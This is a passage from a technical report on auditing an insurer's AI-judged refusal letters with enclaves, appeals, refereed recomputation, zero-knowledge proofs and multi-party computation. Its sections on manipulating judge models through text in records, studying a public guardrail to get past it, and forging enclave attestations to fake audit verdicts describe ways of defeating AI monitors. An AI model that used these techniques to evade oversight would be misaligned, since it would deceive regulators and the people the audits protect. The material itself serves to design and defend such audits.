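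A dishonest party could keep trying edits and questions until one worked. If each attempt had a 10% chance of wrongly clearing a real violation, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about 65% of the time. The designers therefore propose a public log of every appeal and its result, with a few words summarizing each successful one. Someone searching for a loophole would have a long series of rejections in the log, while an honest party would usually have a few quick corrections. A limit on attempts would also be useful, because the log doesn't stop the last attempt from succeeding.

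The insurer already holds its customers' letters, so it gains little from logs it can't read. It could use the signed plan and the appeals without changing how it stores anything.

#### Recurring visits

A fixed question can't reveal a problem nobody thought to ask about, and a correct answer about one system doesn't show that the company isn't using another. The designers therefore combine the enclave with visits by an independent human evaluator, who gets access to the company's data and part of its code. The evaluator decides which questions matter and turns each into an automatic check that might release one bit a week, then returns later to confirm that the checks still cover the systems in use and to look for new questions.

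Between the evaluator's visits, the company could move an activity to a system that the checks don't cover, so the evaluator's access and the timing of visits matter as much as the enclave. An evaluator who visited the insurer would also see some private letters, though far fewer than one who read every month's archive.

#### The state of the prototype

The designers released a prototype that runs sample plans on a real enclave. In its demonstration, a user uploads her chats, and an AI company may ask only what share of them concern work. The enclave releases the totals only for groups of at least three.

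The designers say the prototype is not secure. Anyone can sign in as either party and see both sides' data, and restarting the enclave may erase plans and records. Nobody with an interest in defeating the prototype has tested it. It shows that the steps fit together but gives no evidence that the appeals would work in a real dispute.

### Does a wrongly flagged party always have evidence?

The designers argue that whenever a flag is wrong, some piece of context must show why. The flagged party has a strong motive to produce that evidence, so the designers expect the process to resolve almost any dispute.

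This is plausible when the flag depends on a missing fact. Suppose the checker flags a letter that says "for the reason we gave on 3 March". The insurer can ask the enclave to read the 3 March letter, and if it contains the reason, the flag was wrong.

Other false alarms leave no such evidence:

- The evidence may have existed only in a conversation, or someone may have lost it. If an employee explained the refusal by telephone and nobody recorded the call, the insurer has nothing to submit.
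- Somebody else may hold it. A bank or a customer may have the document that would clear the insurer, and neither has to hand it over.
- The parties may agree on every fact. They can both read "your claim falls outside the terms of your policy" and still disagree about whether it gives a reason. That dispute is about the rule, and more context won't settle it.

Another weakness of edit appeals is that an edit can clear a real violation as easily as a false one. If a letter says "you can apeal to the ombudsman" and correcting the spelling removes the flag, the checker probably misread the letter. If the letter never mentions appeals, adding the sentence also removes the flag, but the violation was real because the customer never received that sentence. Someone therefore has to judge which edits leave the meaning unchanged, and using the same judge model for this may repeat its original mistake.

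The number of appeals could also be overwhelming. The insurer doesn't know in advance which of its 5,560 flags are wrong, so its staff would have to read them all. At five minutes each, that takes about 460 hours a month, or three people working full-time. The designers suggest that a good appeals process makes it safe to use a more sensitive classifier. For the insurer, a checker that caught 95% of violations but wrongly flagged 10% of proper replies would raise 21,700 flags, and fewer than 9% would be real. The suggestion makes more sense for an audit with only one question a week.

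It would take less work to have an independent reviewer read a random sample of the flags. If the reviewer examined 300 and found 29% of them correct, the true share would probably lie within five percentage points of that. The verdict could then include an estimate of between about 1,300 and 1,900 real violations among the flags. The reviewer would have to read 300 private letters, perhaps on the insurer's premises under restrictions like those Illinois allows, but the other 199,700 customers would keep their privacy.

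The parties also need to name someone who can make a final decision. In Bicakci's design for grant proposals, a human panel decides what to fund. The insurer's audit would need an appeals body with the power to open the commitment to a disputed letter and read it. If the body finds the rule ambiguous, it should publish its interpretation so that the parties can amend the checker before the next audit.

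### When two runs disagree

An appeal disputes how the checker read a letter. A different dispute arises when two runs give the same letter different verdicts, even though every condition that affects the numbers was the same. At least one run must then contain an error or a deliberate change.

If two runs of a computation disagree, a third complete run could break the tie, but it would need as much computing power as the others, and two falsified runs could outvote a correct one. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts refereed delegation, in which a referee with little computing power can identify the wrong result as long as at least one run was done honestly. The method relies on the fact that if two computations start from the same point but produce different results, there must be a first step at which they differ.

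Applied to a judge model, the method works roughly like this:

1. Compare the results. Each operator sends the referee a digest of its run's final state. If the digests match, there is nothing to resolve.
2. Find the step. The operators divide their runs into segments and send a digest for the end of each one. The referee finds the first segment that starts the same way in both runs and ends differently. The operators repeat only that segment, with finer divisions, until they have isolated a single step, such as writing one token.
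3. Find the operation. For that step, each operator lists every mathematical operation with digests of its inputs and outputs. The referee looks for the first entry that differs.
4. Decide. If the operators list different operations, the referee consults the model's definition. If they list different inputs, the referee traces those inputs back to the agreed weights or to an earlier result. If only the outputs differ, the referee repeats that one operation.

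Suppose two runs disagree about letter 3,051, but the judge model's first 17 tokens are the same in both. The referee would skip those tokens, find the first operation that differs in the calculation of the 18th, and redo only that operation, which might be a single matrix multiplication.

Arun and colleagues estimate that checking a single operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. They designed the method mainly for disputes over training, where runs are much longer, but it also applies to a model answering questions. In training, if the operators divide the work into 20 segments at each level, they have to repeat less than 6% of it.

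The method needs bit-exact results, so the team wrote a library called RepOps that makes different chips do arithmetic operations in the same order. With RepOps, an 8-billion-parameter model took 98% longer to run on an A100. The tested version supported only 32-bit numbers and one graphics card per run, so it could not handle a judge model spread over eight cards.

*Verde* also assumes that the referee is allowed to see the data, but the insurer's auditor is not. The model's first operation reads the letter's tokens, so a dispute over that operation would reveal them, and later numbers might also reveal something about the text. The referee would therefore have to run in its own enclave. The referee will also accept a wrong result if both runs are dishonest.

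Gensyn, the company where most of the team work, uses the method in a commercial product. According to Gensyn's *Introducing Judge*, several providers run the same judge model, and the client can act as referee if they disagree. The company demonstrated it with a game in which AI models bet on the answer to a reasoning problem as evidence appears, and the judge model decides who was right. The announcement contrasts this with judges behind closed services, which the provider can change without notice. It gives no figures for how often the judge is correct, and a referee can't help when the same mistake appears in every run.

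### Records that influence the judge

A language model receives its instructions and the record as one stream of text, and it doesn't always distinguish between them. Words inside a record can therefore change the verdict, even if they are irrelevant to the rule. In the insurer's audit, the party with the motive to exploit this also controls the software that writes the letters.

A dishonest insurer could use a public checker to test its letters in advance, as it could with a published prompt. Because the checker is deterministic, a letter that passed in private will pass again in the audit. This doesn't break the enclave's seal, so the attestation, the commitment and the second run would all confirm the wrong verdict.

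#### Cleaned inputs

Bicakci's system removes content that a human reader would not see from its canonical inputs, and it also looks for passages that resemble instructions to the model. It records anything suspicious in a report that becomes part of the signed bundle, so the applicant can't later deny that the material was there and the auditor can see what the system changed. In the insurer's case, the report would have to stay private because it might quote a customer's letter, but the enclave could release the number of suspicious letters instead.

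Cleaning works best on material that doesn't belong in a letter. It can't remove ordinary, visible sentences without changing the evidence, and a filter catches only what its designers anticipated. Bicakci describes the problem as open.

#### Randomly chosen judges

The auditor-in-a-box designers suggest approving several interchangeable models and choosing one at random when the check runs. Text that misleads one model may not mislead the others, so someone trying to cheat would have to prepare for all of them.

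Each letter should have its own draw. Suppose the plan lists five models and the insurer has found wording that misleads two of them. With one draw for the whole month, there would be a 40% chance that all 140 bad letters pass. With a new draw for each letter, about 56 would pass and the other three models could catch the remaining 84. The draw must also happen after the insurer commits to its letters, and the audit record must include it so that a second party can repeat the run.

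Choosing the judge model at random helps more when the models behave differently from one another. Models with similar training may share a weakness, and the designers give no measurements. Random choice also makes the audit less fair to an honest insurer, because judges often disagree about ordinary records, so a borderline letter could pass or fail by luck.

The designers also suggest that each side add its own secret filter in front of the judge, so that the other side can't study it in advance. A secret filter or judge creates a new risk, because its owner could program it to raise a false alarm whenever it finds some unrelated fact about the insurer. The alarm would fail on appeal, but by then it would have revealed the fact. If only the majority verdict of five models from five suppliers were released, three suppliers would have to cooperate for such a scheme to work.

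#### Signed evidence

Rowstron accepts that a system that must read raw files can't screen out every attempt to influence it, and concentrates on preserving evidence. The Prover's signed list of digests prevents it from changing its files to suit the questions. Both agents also sign a chain of digests that includes every file the Auditor reads. If the Prover hides a file from a search and the Auditor later finds it, the Auditor can detect the omission and stop.

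A manipulated audit may still end in a pass, but the Prover will have signed a permanent record of what it submitted. Rowstron expects this to deter cheating and believes a dishonest Prover is highly likely to be caught. The test on 21 repositories is little help in judging that, because their code was already public.

Evidence is also a deterrent only if someone is likely to examine it. Only the Prover can open the Auditor's full log, so a dishonest Prover would keep it closed, although an honest one could produce it in court to defend its verdict. The insurer's contract should therefore let an independent reviewer open some letters at random every month, including letters that passed, and treat a refusal as a failure.

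### Proof-of-Guardrail

The insurer could also run a checker before it sends each reply and attach a certificate showing that the checker ran. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built such a system for AI agents and describe it in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. A guardrail is a filter that blocks or changes an agent's unsafe requests and answers. Users normally have to trust the developer's claim that it is running.

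In their system, an enclave first loads and measures a public program that contains the guardrail. The developer then adds its private agent, and everything the agent receives or produces goes through that program. The certificate contains:

- *m*, the measurement of the public program, including the guardrail and its settings
- *d* = *H*(*x*, *r*), a digest of the user's request *x* and the response *r*
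- the enclave platform's signature on both.

Anyone with the public program, the request and the response can check the certificate offline. The certificate doesn't cover the agent, which stays secret. In the version the team demonstrated in a chat app, the digest also leaves out the request, so a user can confirm that the response went through the guardrail but not which question it answered.

Verification detected all 210 of the team's attempts to change the guardrail's code, the certificate or the response. The guardrails and the agent took 25% to 38% longer on Amazon's enclaves than on an ordinary machine. The paper reports an average delay of 34%, although its four measurements average 30%. Producing a certificate took another tenth of a second. The enclave needed a larger machine, which cost 18.5 times as much per hour.

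Jin and colleagues warn against presenting the certificate as proof of safety. In their test on harmful content, the guardrail, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of unsafe examples and flagged 11% of safe ones, and 41% of its flags were wrong. If the insurer's checker had the same error rates and 1% of replies broke the rule, it would raise about 22,860 flags, and fewer than 5% would be correct. That share is far below the test's 59% because violations would be much rarer among the insurer's replies.

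A developer could also study the public guardrail and learn to get past it. In the paper's example, a financial news agent gives users misleading advice with a valid certificate attached. A flaw in the measured program might let the private agent bypass the guardrail altogether, so the team recommends letting the developer load only text that the enclave won't execute.

The experiments also relied on outside services to run the models, one of which was Llama Guard 3. The certificate therefore identifies the program that called the service, but the user has to trust that the service ran the right model. The insurer could avoid this by running its judge model inside the enclave. It should also publish the judge's measured error rates with the certificate, since a customer or regulator cannot infer them from a valid signature.

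## Trust in the hardware and the alternatives to it

Trusting a valid signature also requires trusting the hardware that produced it. The insurance regulator accepts "fail, 140 replies" because a chip signed it. Anyone who could forge the chip's signature could change that result to "pass" without altering the rule, the checker or the letters.

### Who has to be trusted

An auditor who relies on an attestation report has to trust the chip maker to keep its keys safe. As Gloria Z explains, anyone who held a chip's key, or could certify a new one, could produce a valid report for any software without having the chip. The auditor also has to trust the maker to have built the enclave correctly, since outsiders can't inspect how it designs and manufactures its chips. The maker's firmware matters as much as the silicon because it helps take the measurement and guard the protected memory. The auditor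 also has to consider who has physical access to the machine.

If the judge model runs on a graphics card, the audit depends on the card's manufacturer as well as the processor's. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system in which the verifier checks an Intel report on the software and an NVIDIA report on the card. The card releases its encryption keys only after both checks succeed. Outsiders are still working out how NVIDIA's part functions. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) set out to explain its inner workings to give other researchers a basis for testing its security.

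The protection also varies between generations of card. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), NVIDIA's H100 encrypts data travelling between the processor and the card, but not data in the card's memory or on the direct links between cards. The later B100 encrypts both. The two pilots between organisations described earlier used an H100.

Designers of audit systems usually assume this hardware works. *PAL*M* (2026), a proposal for attesting properties of large generative models, assumes that Intel's processor and NVIDIA's card work as described and excludes physical attacks from its threat model. Such a design is secure only if someone trustworthy guards the machine.

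### Attacks published in 2025 and 2026

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, describe a physical attack on enclaves that used less than $1,000 of second-hand equipment, and they consider it within reach of a hobbyist. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system. Supporters of enclaves used to argue that physical attacks needed a laboratory and expensive equipment, and earlier research had put the cost at about $170,000.

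Using the attack, the team extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine with fully trusted, up-to-date status. They could use that key to sign a report for any software running on any computer. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running AI workloads with no protection, and extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on an AMD Zen 5 processor.

Two attacks disclosed a month earlier worked only on servers with an older type of memory. In Battering RAM, researchers at KU Leuven extracted protected data using limited physical access and a device they built for less than €50. The other attack, WireTap, let users present valid Intel attestations for work they had run outside the enclave (Goodin, 2025, *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*).

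Guards and locked cages do not stop some newer attacks, which need only software. According to Tom's Hardware, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed one called Fabricked in April 2026. It lets a malicious cloud host on AMD's EPYC servers read and change supposedly protected memory and forge attestation reports. The researchers reported that it succeeded every time. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes another software attack that extracted the secret seed for a chip's attestation key from AMD's older EPYC Milan processors.

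#### The manufacturers' replies

Intel and AMD don't regard the physical attacks as failures of their products. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the affected processors, including the Xeon 6, and repeats that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning any mitigation. NVIDIA told Goodin that physical controls, together with protections such as Intel's, reduce the risk to its cards.

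An Intel spokesman told Goodin that stronger memory protection would involve significant trade-offs in the total cost of ownership. Chuang and colleagues write that Intel has ruled out updating the memory encryption on existing processors, so they expect this attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

HD Moore, a security researcher whom Goodin interviewed, was surprised that the manufacturers exclude physical access "when it's the entire point". The manufacturers' marketing has encouraged people to expect that protection. Goodin found that NVIDIA had claimed protection against "anyone with physical access to the servers".

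The exclusion is reasonable for a customer who rents a server from a large cloud company, because the company controls its buildings and has little to gain from attacking its customers. It would be a serious gap if the insurer kept the audit machine in its own server room, because the insurer would have physical access, control of the operating system and a reason to cheat.

### What a broken enclave means for an audit

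With a stolen attestation key, the insurer could forge a "pass" verdict without running the checker. It could attach a report containing the agreed measurement and the auditor's nonce, and every signature check would succeed. A thief outside the insurer could use the same key to impersonate the enclave, and the insurer would then encrypt its customers' letters to a key the thief controls.

If memory protection fails, an attacker can see whatever the enclave is reading. The insurer would gain little from this because it already has the letters, although it could learn a prompt that the auditor wanted to keep secret. A dishonest employee of the cloud company could read the letters. If the attacker can also change memory, as Fabricked allows, the verdict is no longer reliable.

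The machine should therefore belong to a third party that has no interest in the verdict or the letters. The auditor also needs to confirm where the machine is, because an ordinary attestation report doesn't show whether a chip is in a guarded data centre or somebody's basement. Chuang and colleagues report that some services now verify that a chip belongs to a secure cloud, or are introducing lists of individual chips known to be in safe places. An auditor with such a list could reject a report signed with any other chip's key, even if the signature was valid. The cloud company would remain a weak point, and Goodin notes that it is unclear whether a government could order such a company to attack its own enclaves.

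These attacks also weaken the case for rerunning the check in a second enclave. The earlier estimate of its benefit assumed that breaking one enclave doesn't make the other easier to break, but someone with TEE.fail equipment and access to both machines could attack an Intel server and an AMD server in the same room. In the worst case, forging both would be as likely as forging one. Using different manufacturers helps much more if different companies also house the machines.

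Some checks don't depend on a chip. Suppose the insurer forges a clean verdict for a month in which 140 of its 20,000 refusals broke the rule. An independent reviewer who reads 300 randomly chosen refusal letters would have an 88% chance of finding at least one violation. The reviewer would have to see private letters, but no one could use a stolen key to alter them, because the insurer committed to them beforehand.

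Nobody may know when a thief first obtained a key, so once someone discovers the theft, every verdict signed with that key is in doubt, including the genuine ones. The insurer would then have to rerun those audits on another machine, as with revoked firmware.

#### Corruption after a correct start

CISPA's *StackWarp* (2026) reports a flaw that threatens the integrity of protected virtual machines on AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5, without the attacker reading their memory in plain text. A checker on such a machine could start with the right measurement and later produce a wrong verdict. Requesting another report at the end wouldn't reveal this, because it would repeat the measurement taken at the start.

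Disabling remote logins doesn't rule out later changes to the software either. Gloria Z warns that an attacker who compromises the operating system's kernel could replace program files or alter the configuration. The measurement may also omit important settings from the start. The security firm Trail of Bits heavily emphasized such gaps in its audit of WhatsApp's enclave design. For example, the insurer's checker might read its limit on the number of unclear letters from a file that the measurement doesn't cover.

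Tinfoil, the company that supplied the enclaves for Pour Demain's test, reduces this risk with a measured start-up program. The program enforces a fixed configuration, collects attestations from the graphics cards and adds the results to the signed report. This closes the gap in the settings but doesn't detect memory corruption during the run. Repeating the computation on a separate machine can detect it, unless the same corruption occurs there.

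### Which opponents can an enclave withstand?

In a June 2026 analysis written for a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Gloria Z distinguishes two opponents. In commercial computing, the opponent is a dishonest operator who wants to cut corners. Under an international treaty on AI, it could be a state that secretly trains a powerful model. That state might have a large intelligence service, influence over chip makers, and access to the data centre long before inspectors arrive. A rival would probably refuse to rely only on chips from companies based in that state.

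The insurer is much closer to the commercial opponent. It might pay an engineer to alter an audit, but it is unlikely to persuade Intel or NVIDIA to certify a false key. An enclave in a neutral data centre is therefore reasonable protection against the insurer, though it would be inadequate between rival states.

Gloria Z is nevertheless optimistic about using enclaves for governance. Apple, Google, WhatsApp and Tinfoil already use them, or have published plans to, so that customers can confirm nobody else can read their conversations. An outside auditor could run much the same check as a customer's app does. She expects commercial demand to fund better security and more transparent code, which public overseers could reuse. Open chip designs, such as those from the OpenTitan project, would let outsiders examine more of the hardware.

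She also identifies two problems without a settled solution. The first is that manufacturers control the keys, though a chip that derived its identity from its own physical irregularities might reduce that control. The second is undeclared computing, because an operator can start another virtual machine beside the one an auditor verifies. She roughly estimates that 1% of a data centre with 10,000 chips could do 10²⁴ calculations in about 100 days, enough to reach the strict threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty.

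Critics of the proposal disagree about how useful open hardware would be. One argument is that a chip's design is simpler to audit than the Linux operating system that runs on it, and that a law could make manufacturers show their designs to experts under a confidentiality agreement. Such disclosure would suit a national regulator but would be less convincing to a foreign government, which would have to trust the experts.

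#### Could the same machinery widen surveillance?

Other critics object to the purpose rather than the engineering. They argue that a system for monitoring private conversations without reading them could easily be turned into one that does read them, and that governments will do this. They cite laws to protect children online as an example of how a limited aim can justify wide surveillance. Some also point out that companies have long used secure hardware to enforce copy protection and restrict what people may do with their own devices.

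In a more ambitious version of the proposal, every new AI chip would run only software from an approved list, much as an iPhone runs only approved apps. Inspectors would no longer need to account for every calculation, but whoever controlled the list could ban software for political reasons.

Defenders reply that people already tell chatbots intimate things, and that the companies behind most of these services can read what they say. An enclave that keeps conversations from the company and releases only the answers to agreed questions would give those people more privacy than they have now.

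That reply is correct about present services, but the hardware can't guarantee that the questions stay limited, because an enclave enforces whatever scope its software sets. If the insurer and the regulator agreed to search the letters for signs of benefit fraud, the enclave would run that search just as reliably. The new checker would have a different measurement, but customers would notice only if somebody published it. The auditor-in-a-box design requires both sides, but not the customers, to sign any change of scope. A legal limit on the audit's questions, with a public list of every approved checker, would protect customers better than any improvement to the chip.

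### Zero-knowledge proofs of a model's run

A zero-knowledge proof would let the insurer run the checker on its own computers without asking anyone to trust them. Along with the verdict, it would publish a proof of this claim:

*F*(*m*₁, …, *m*ₙ) = 140, and *c*ᵢ = *H*(*r*ᵢ, *m*ᵢ) for every *i*

Here *F* is the declared checker, which counts the failures. *m*ᵢ is letter *i*, *r*ᵢ is its secret random number, and *c*ᵢ is the commitment that the insurer published when it sent the letter. The checker, the commitments and the total are public. The letters, the random numbers and the verdict on each letter stay hidden. If the judge model's weights are also secret, the insurer can publish a commitment to them and prove that it used those weights.

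Anyone can check the proof with far less work than repeating the run. A false proof has a negligible chance of passing if the underlying mathematics is sound and the software has no serious bugs. A valid proof, like a sealed verdict, could still be based on invented letters or a judge model's misreadings.

Whoever creates the proof also needs all the inputs. The insurer already holds the letters, but it would have to see the auditor's prompt, so the auditor couldn't keep the prompt secret. A proof wouldn't be enough if an auditor wanted to put private test questions to a developer's private model, because the developer would have to see the questions to run the model and prove the result.

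#### Why the arithmetic has to be exact

Most proof systems work with equations between whole numbers, usually the remainders after dividing by a large prime. This arithmetic is exact, so a sum has the same value in any order. A chip running a language model rounds numbers as it computes, so the order of addition can change the result, and a proof would have to account for every rounding.

Developers therefore multiply the model's numbers by a fixed scale and round them to whole numbers before the run. With a scale of 1,000, the judge's score of 4.5 and the two contributions of 0.012 from the earlier example become 4,500, 12 and 12. These sum to 4,524 in either order, so the discrepancy that changed a verdict disappears.

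Multiplication takes an extra step. The product of 4,500 and 12 is 54,000, but the scale has also been multiplied by itself and is now a million. To return to a scale of 1,000, the program divides by 1,000 and gets 54, which represents 0.054. The proof must include evidence that the division was correct:

54,000 = 1,000 × 54 + 0, with a remainder of at least 0 and less than 1,000

Functions such as exponentials have no simple whole-number form, so developers can replace them with agreed tables and prove that each value came from the right table. The proof also has to cover all of the billions of multiplications that a judge model performs for every token.

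*IMMACULATE* reports that two existing systems for proving language models' answers, zkLLM and zkGPT, require the model to compute in whole numbers, which modern graphics chips handle inefficiently. The converted model can also give different answers from the original in close cases. The insurer would have to declare the whole-number version as its judge and measure that version's error rates, but every correct run would then give the same answer on any chip.

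Gloria Z estimates that proving an answer slows a model down by several orders of magnitude. If a proof cost 1,000 times as much as an ordinary run, checking all 200,000 letters would cost about $72,000 a month instead of $72. Proving only the random sample of 430 refusals suggested earlier would cost about $155, or $1,550 if a proof cost 10,000 times as much as an ordinary run. These figures leave out the judge's instructions, but at such costs a practical scheme would prove only a small sample.

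### IMMACULATE's random checks

In *IMMACULATE*, published in February 2026, an auditor poses as a customer to check which model a company runs. A company could save money by substituting a smaller model or compressing the advertised one more than it admits. It could also bill customers for hidden reasoning tokens that the model never produced. Customers see only the answer, so they can't easily detect any of this.

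The company first publishes a commitment to a full-precision version of its model, which serves as the reference. It then answers requests with ordinary rounding and commits to the token scores. For each request that turns out to be a test, the company runs the reference on the same text, making it follow the same tokens, and has to prove how far the original scores were from the reference's.

The measure of distance used in the main tests is total variation:

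TV(*p*, *q*) = ½ × Σ |*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|

Here *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ are the probabilities that the two versions give to token *i*. If one version gives "pass" 70% and "fail" 30%, and the other gives them 60% and 40%, the distance is 0.1. Honest rounding rarely produces a distance that large, as the share of tokens above 0.1 shows:

| Advertised model | Honest run | Compressed to 8 bits | Smaller model substituted |
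|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 0.017% | 1.7% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.17% | 4.8% | 28% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.074% | 5.5% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.0066% | 1.6% | Not tested |

The auditor flags an answer if too many of its tokens exceed a set distance. The researchers chose strict limits to avoid accusing honest companies, so the method caught only 1.3% to 10.3% of the answers from compressed models. It caught 42% to 99% of those from a smaller model.

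Even a low detection rate is enough against a company that cheats often. If it cheats on a fraction α of requests and the auditor recognises a fraction *d* of those answers, the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of catching at least one is:

*N* = log 0.05 / log(1 − α × *d*)

For a company that cheats on 10% of requests, with a detection rate of 1%, *N* is about 3,000. *IMMACULATE* proposes roughly that many checks a day and would reject a company only after at least four flags. The cheating company would then have at least a 30% chance of failing on any given day and about a 0.002% chance of passing 30 days in a row. According to the paper, an honest company would fail on fewer than one day in ten million.

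The researchers tested only thousands of requests and saw no false alarms, so they estimated the rate of one in 100,000 per request by using a statistical model to extrapolate from the most extreme honest results. The true rate could be higher if real traffic contains unusual requests that were not in the tests.

Recording and committing to the scores reduced the company's throughput by 0.3% to 1.0%. Each check took 400 to 900 times as long as generating the original answer, but this matters little when the auditor selects fewer than one request in 100,000.

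However, the prototype ran the reference model inside an Intel enclave, on ordinary processor cores, instead of creating zero-knowledge proofs. *IMMACULATE* presents its method as independent of trusted hardware, and a later version could replace the enclave with such proofs, but they would probably require much more computation. The published results are good evidence that the sampling and the comparison of scores work, but they provide no evidence that an auditor can already do without the kind of enclave that TEE.fail broke.

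The method also assumes that the company wants to save money and cheats on at least a tenth of requests. An insurer that substituted a smaller judge model for only 140 of its 200,000 letters would be much harder to catch. At the lowest detection rate for a substituted model, 42%, the insurer's auditor would need about 10,200 checks for a 95% chance of flagging even one substitution. The auditor would do better to check the verdicts on refusals directly.

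### Computing on data that nobody sees

Multi-party computation lets several organisations calculate a result together without showing one another their inputs. A simple version splits each secret number into random-looking shares. Suppose two computers want to add 7 and 5, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 100:

- 7 becomes 58 and 49, because 58 + 49 = 107, which leaves 7.
- 5 becomes 81 and 24, because 81 + 24 = 105, which leaves 5.
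- The first computer adds 58 and 81 and keeps 39. The second adds 49 and 24 and gets 73.
- Together, 39 and 73 make 112, which leaves 12.

Neither computer can work out the original numbers from its own shares. The two operators could recover them by pooling their shares, so secrecy depends on at least one operator refusing. Addition adds little overhead because each computer works alone, but multiplication usually requires them to exchange data. A judge model's billions of multiplications per token would therefore create a great deal of network traffic. Simple versions also assume that everyone follows the procedure, and detecting a participant who doesn't adds work.

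This approach suits the test with two secrets because the developer can share out its weights and the auditor can share out its questions without either seeing the other's secret. It is less useful for the insurer, which already has the letters and would need the protection mainly if the auditor's prompt were secret.

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer run calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it. The insurer could send encrypted letters to an outside computer, which would return an encrypted verdict. Only the holder of the decryption key could read the verdict. If the insurer held the key, the auditor would need further proof that the insurer had reported the verdict truthfully. The encryption alone also wouldn't show that the outside computer had run the agreed checker.

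According to Gloria Z, researchers seem to agree that enclaves are more practical for running models privately than methods such as fully homomorphic encryption. SealCall also works on encrypted data and avoids much of the computation by comparing short lists of numbers, but the insurer needs a model that can read a letter and decide whether it gives a reason.

### The methods compared

An enclave in a neutral data centre is the most practical way to run a monthly check of every letter with a large judge model. Recomputation and human review of small samples can catch some of the failures that attestation can't reveal. Zero-knowledge proofs would be worth the extra computation mainly where the parties can't agree on a chip maker or a place to keep the machine.

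| Method | Who or what must be trusted | Cost | Example of scale | Who sees the private data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave | The chip makers, their keys and firmware, and whoever houses the machine | Between 6.7% and 73.9% more time in the tests on graphics cards | GLM-5.1, with about 744 billion parameters | Nobody else, unless the protection fails |
| Recomputation on an ordinary machine | At least one of the two parties running the checker | A second full run, or less for a sample; matching bits usually needs the same type of chip | Qwen3-235B, which gave 1,000 identical texts with batch-invariant kernels | The second party reads every letter it rechecks |
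| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics and the proof software | Several orders of magnitude more than an ordinary run, according to Gloria Z | Language models converted to whole numbers; *IMMACULATE*'s test with a 70-billion-parameter model used an enclave instead | Only the party that creates the proof |
| Multi-party computation | At least one participant who won't pool its shares | Heavy network traffic, because multiplications require an exchange of data | Better suited to small calculations than to a large judge model | Nobody sees another party's inputs, unless the participants pool their shares |
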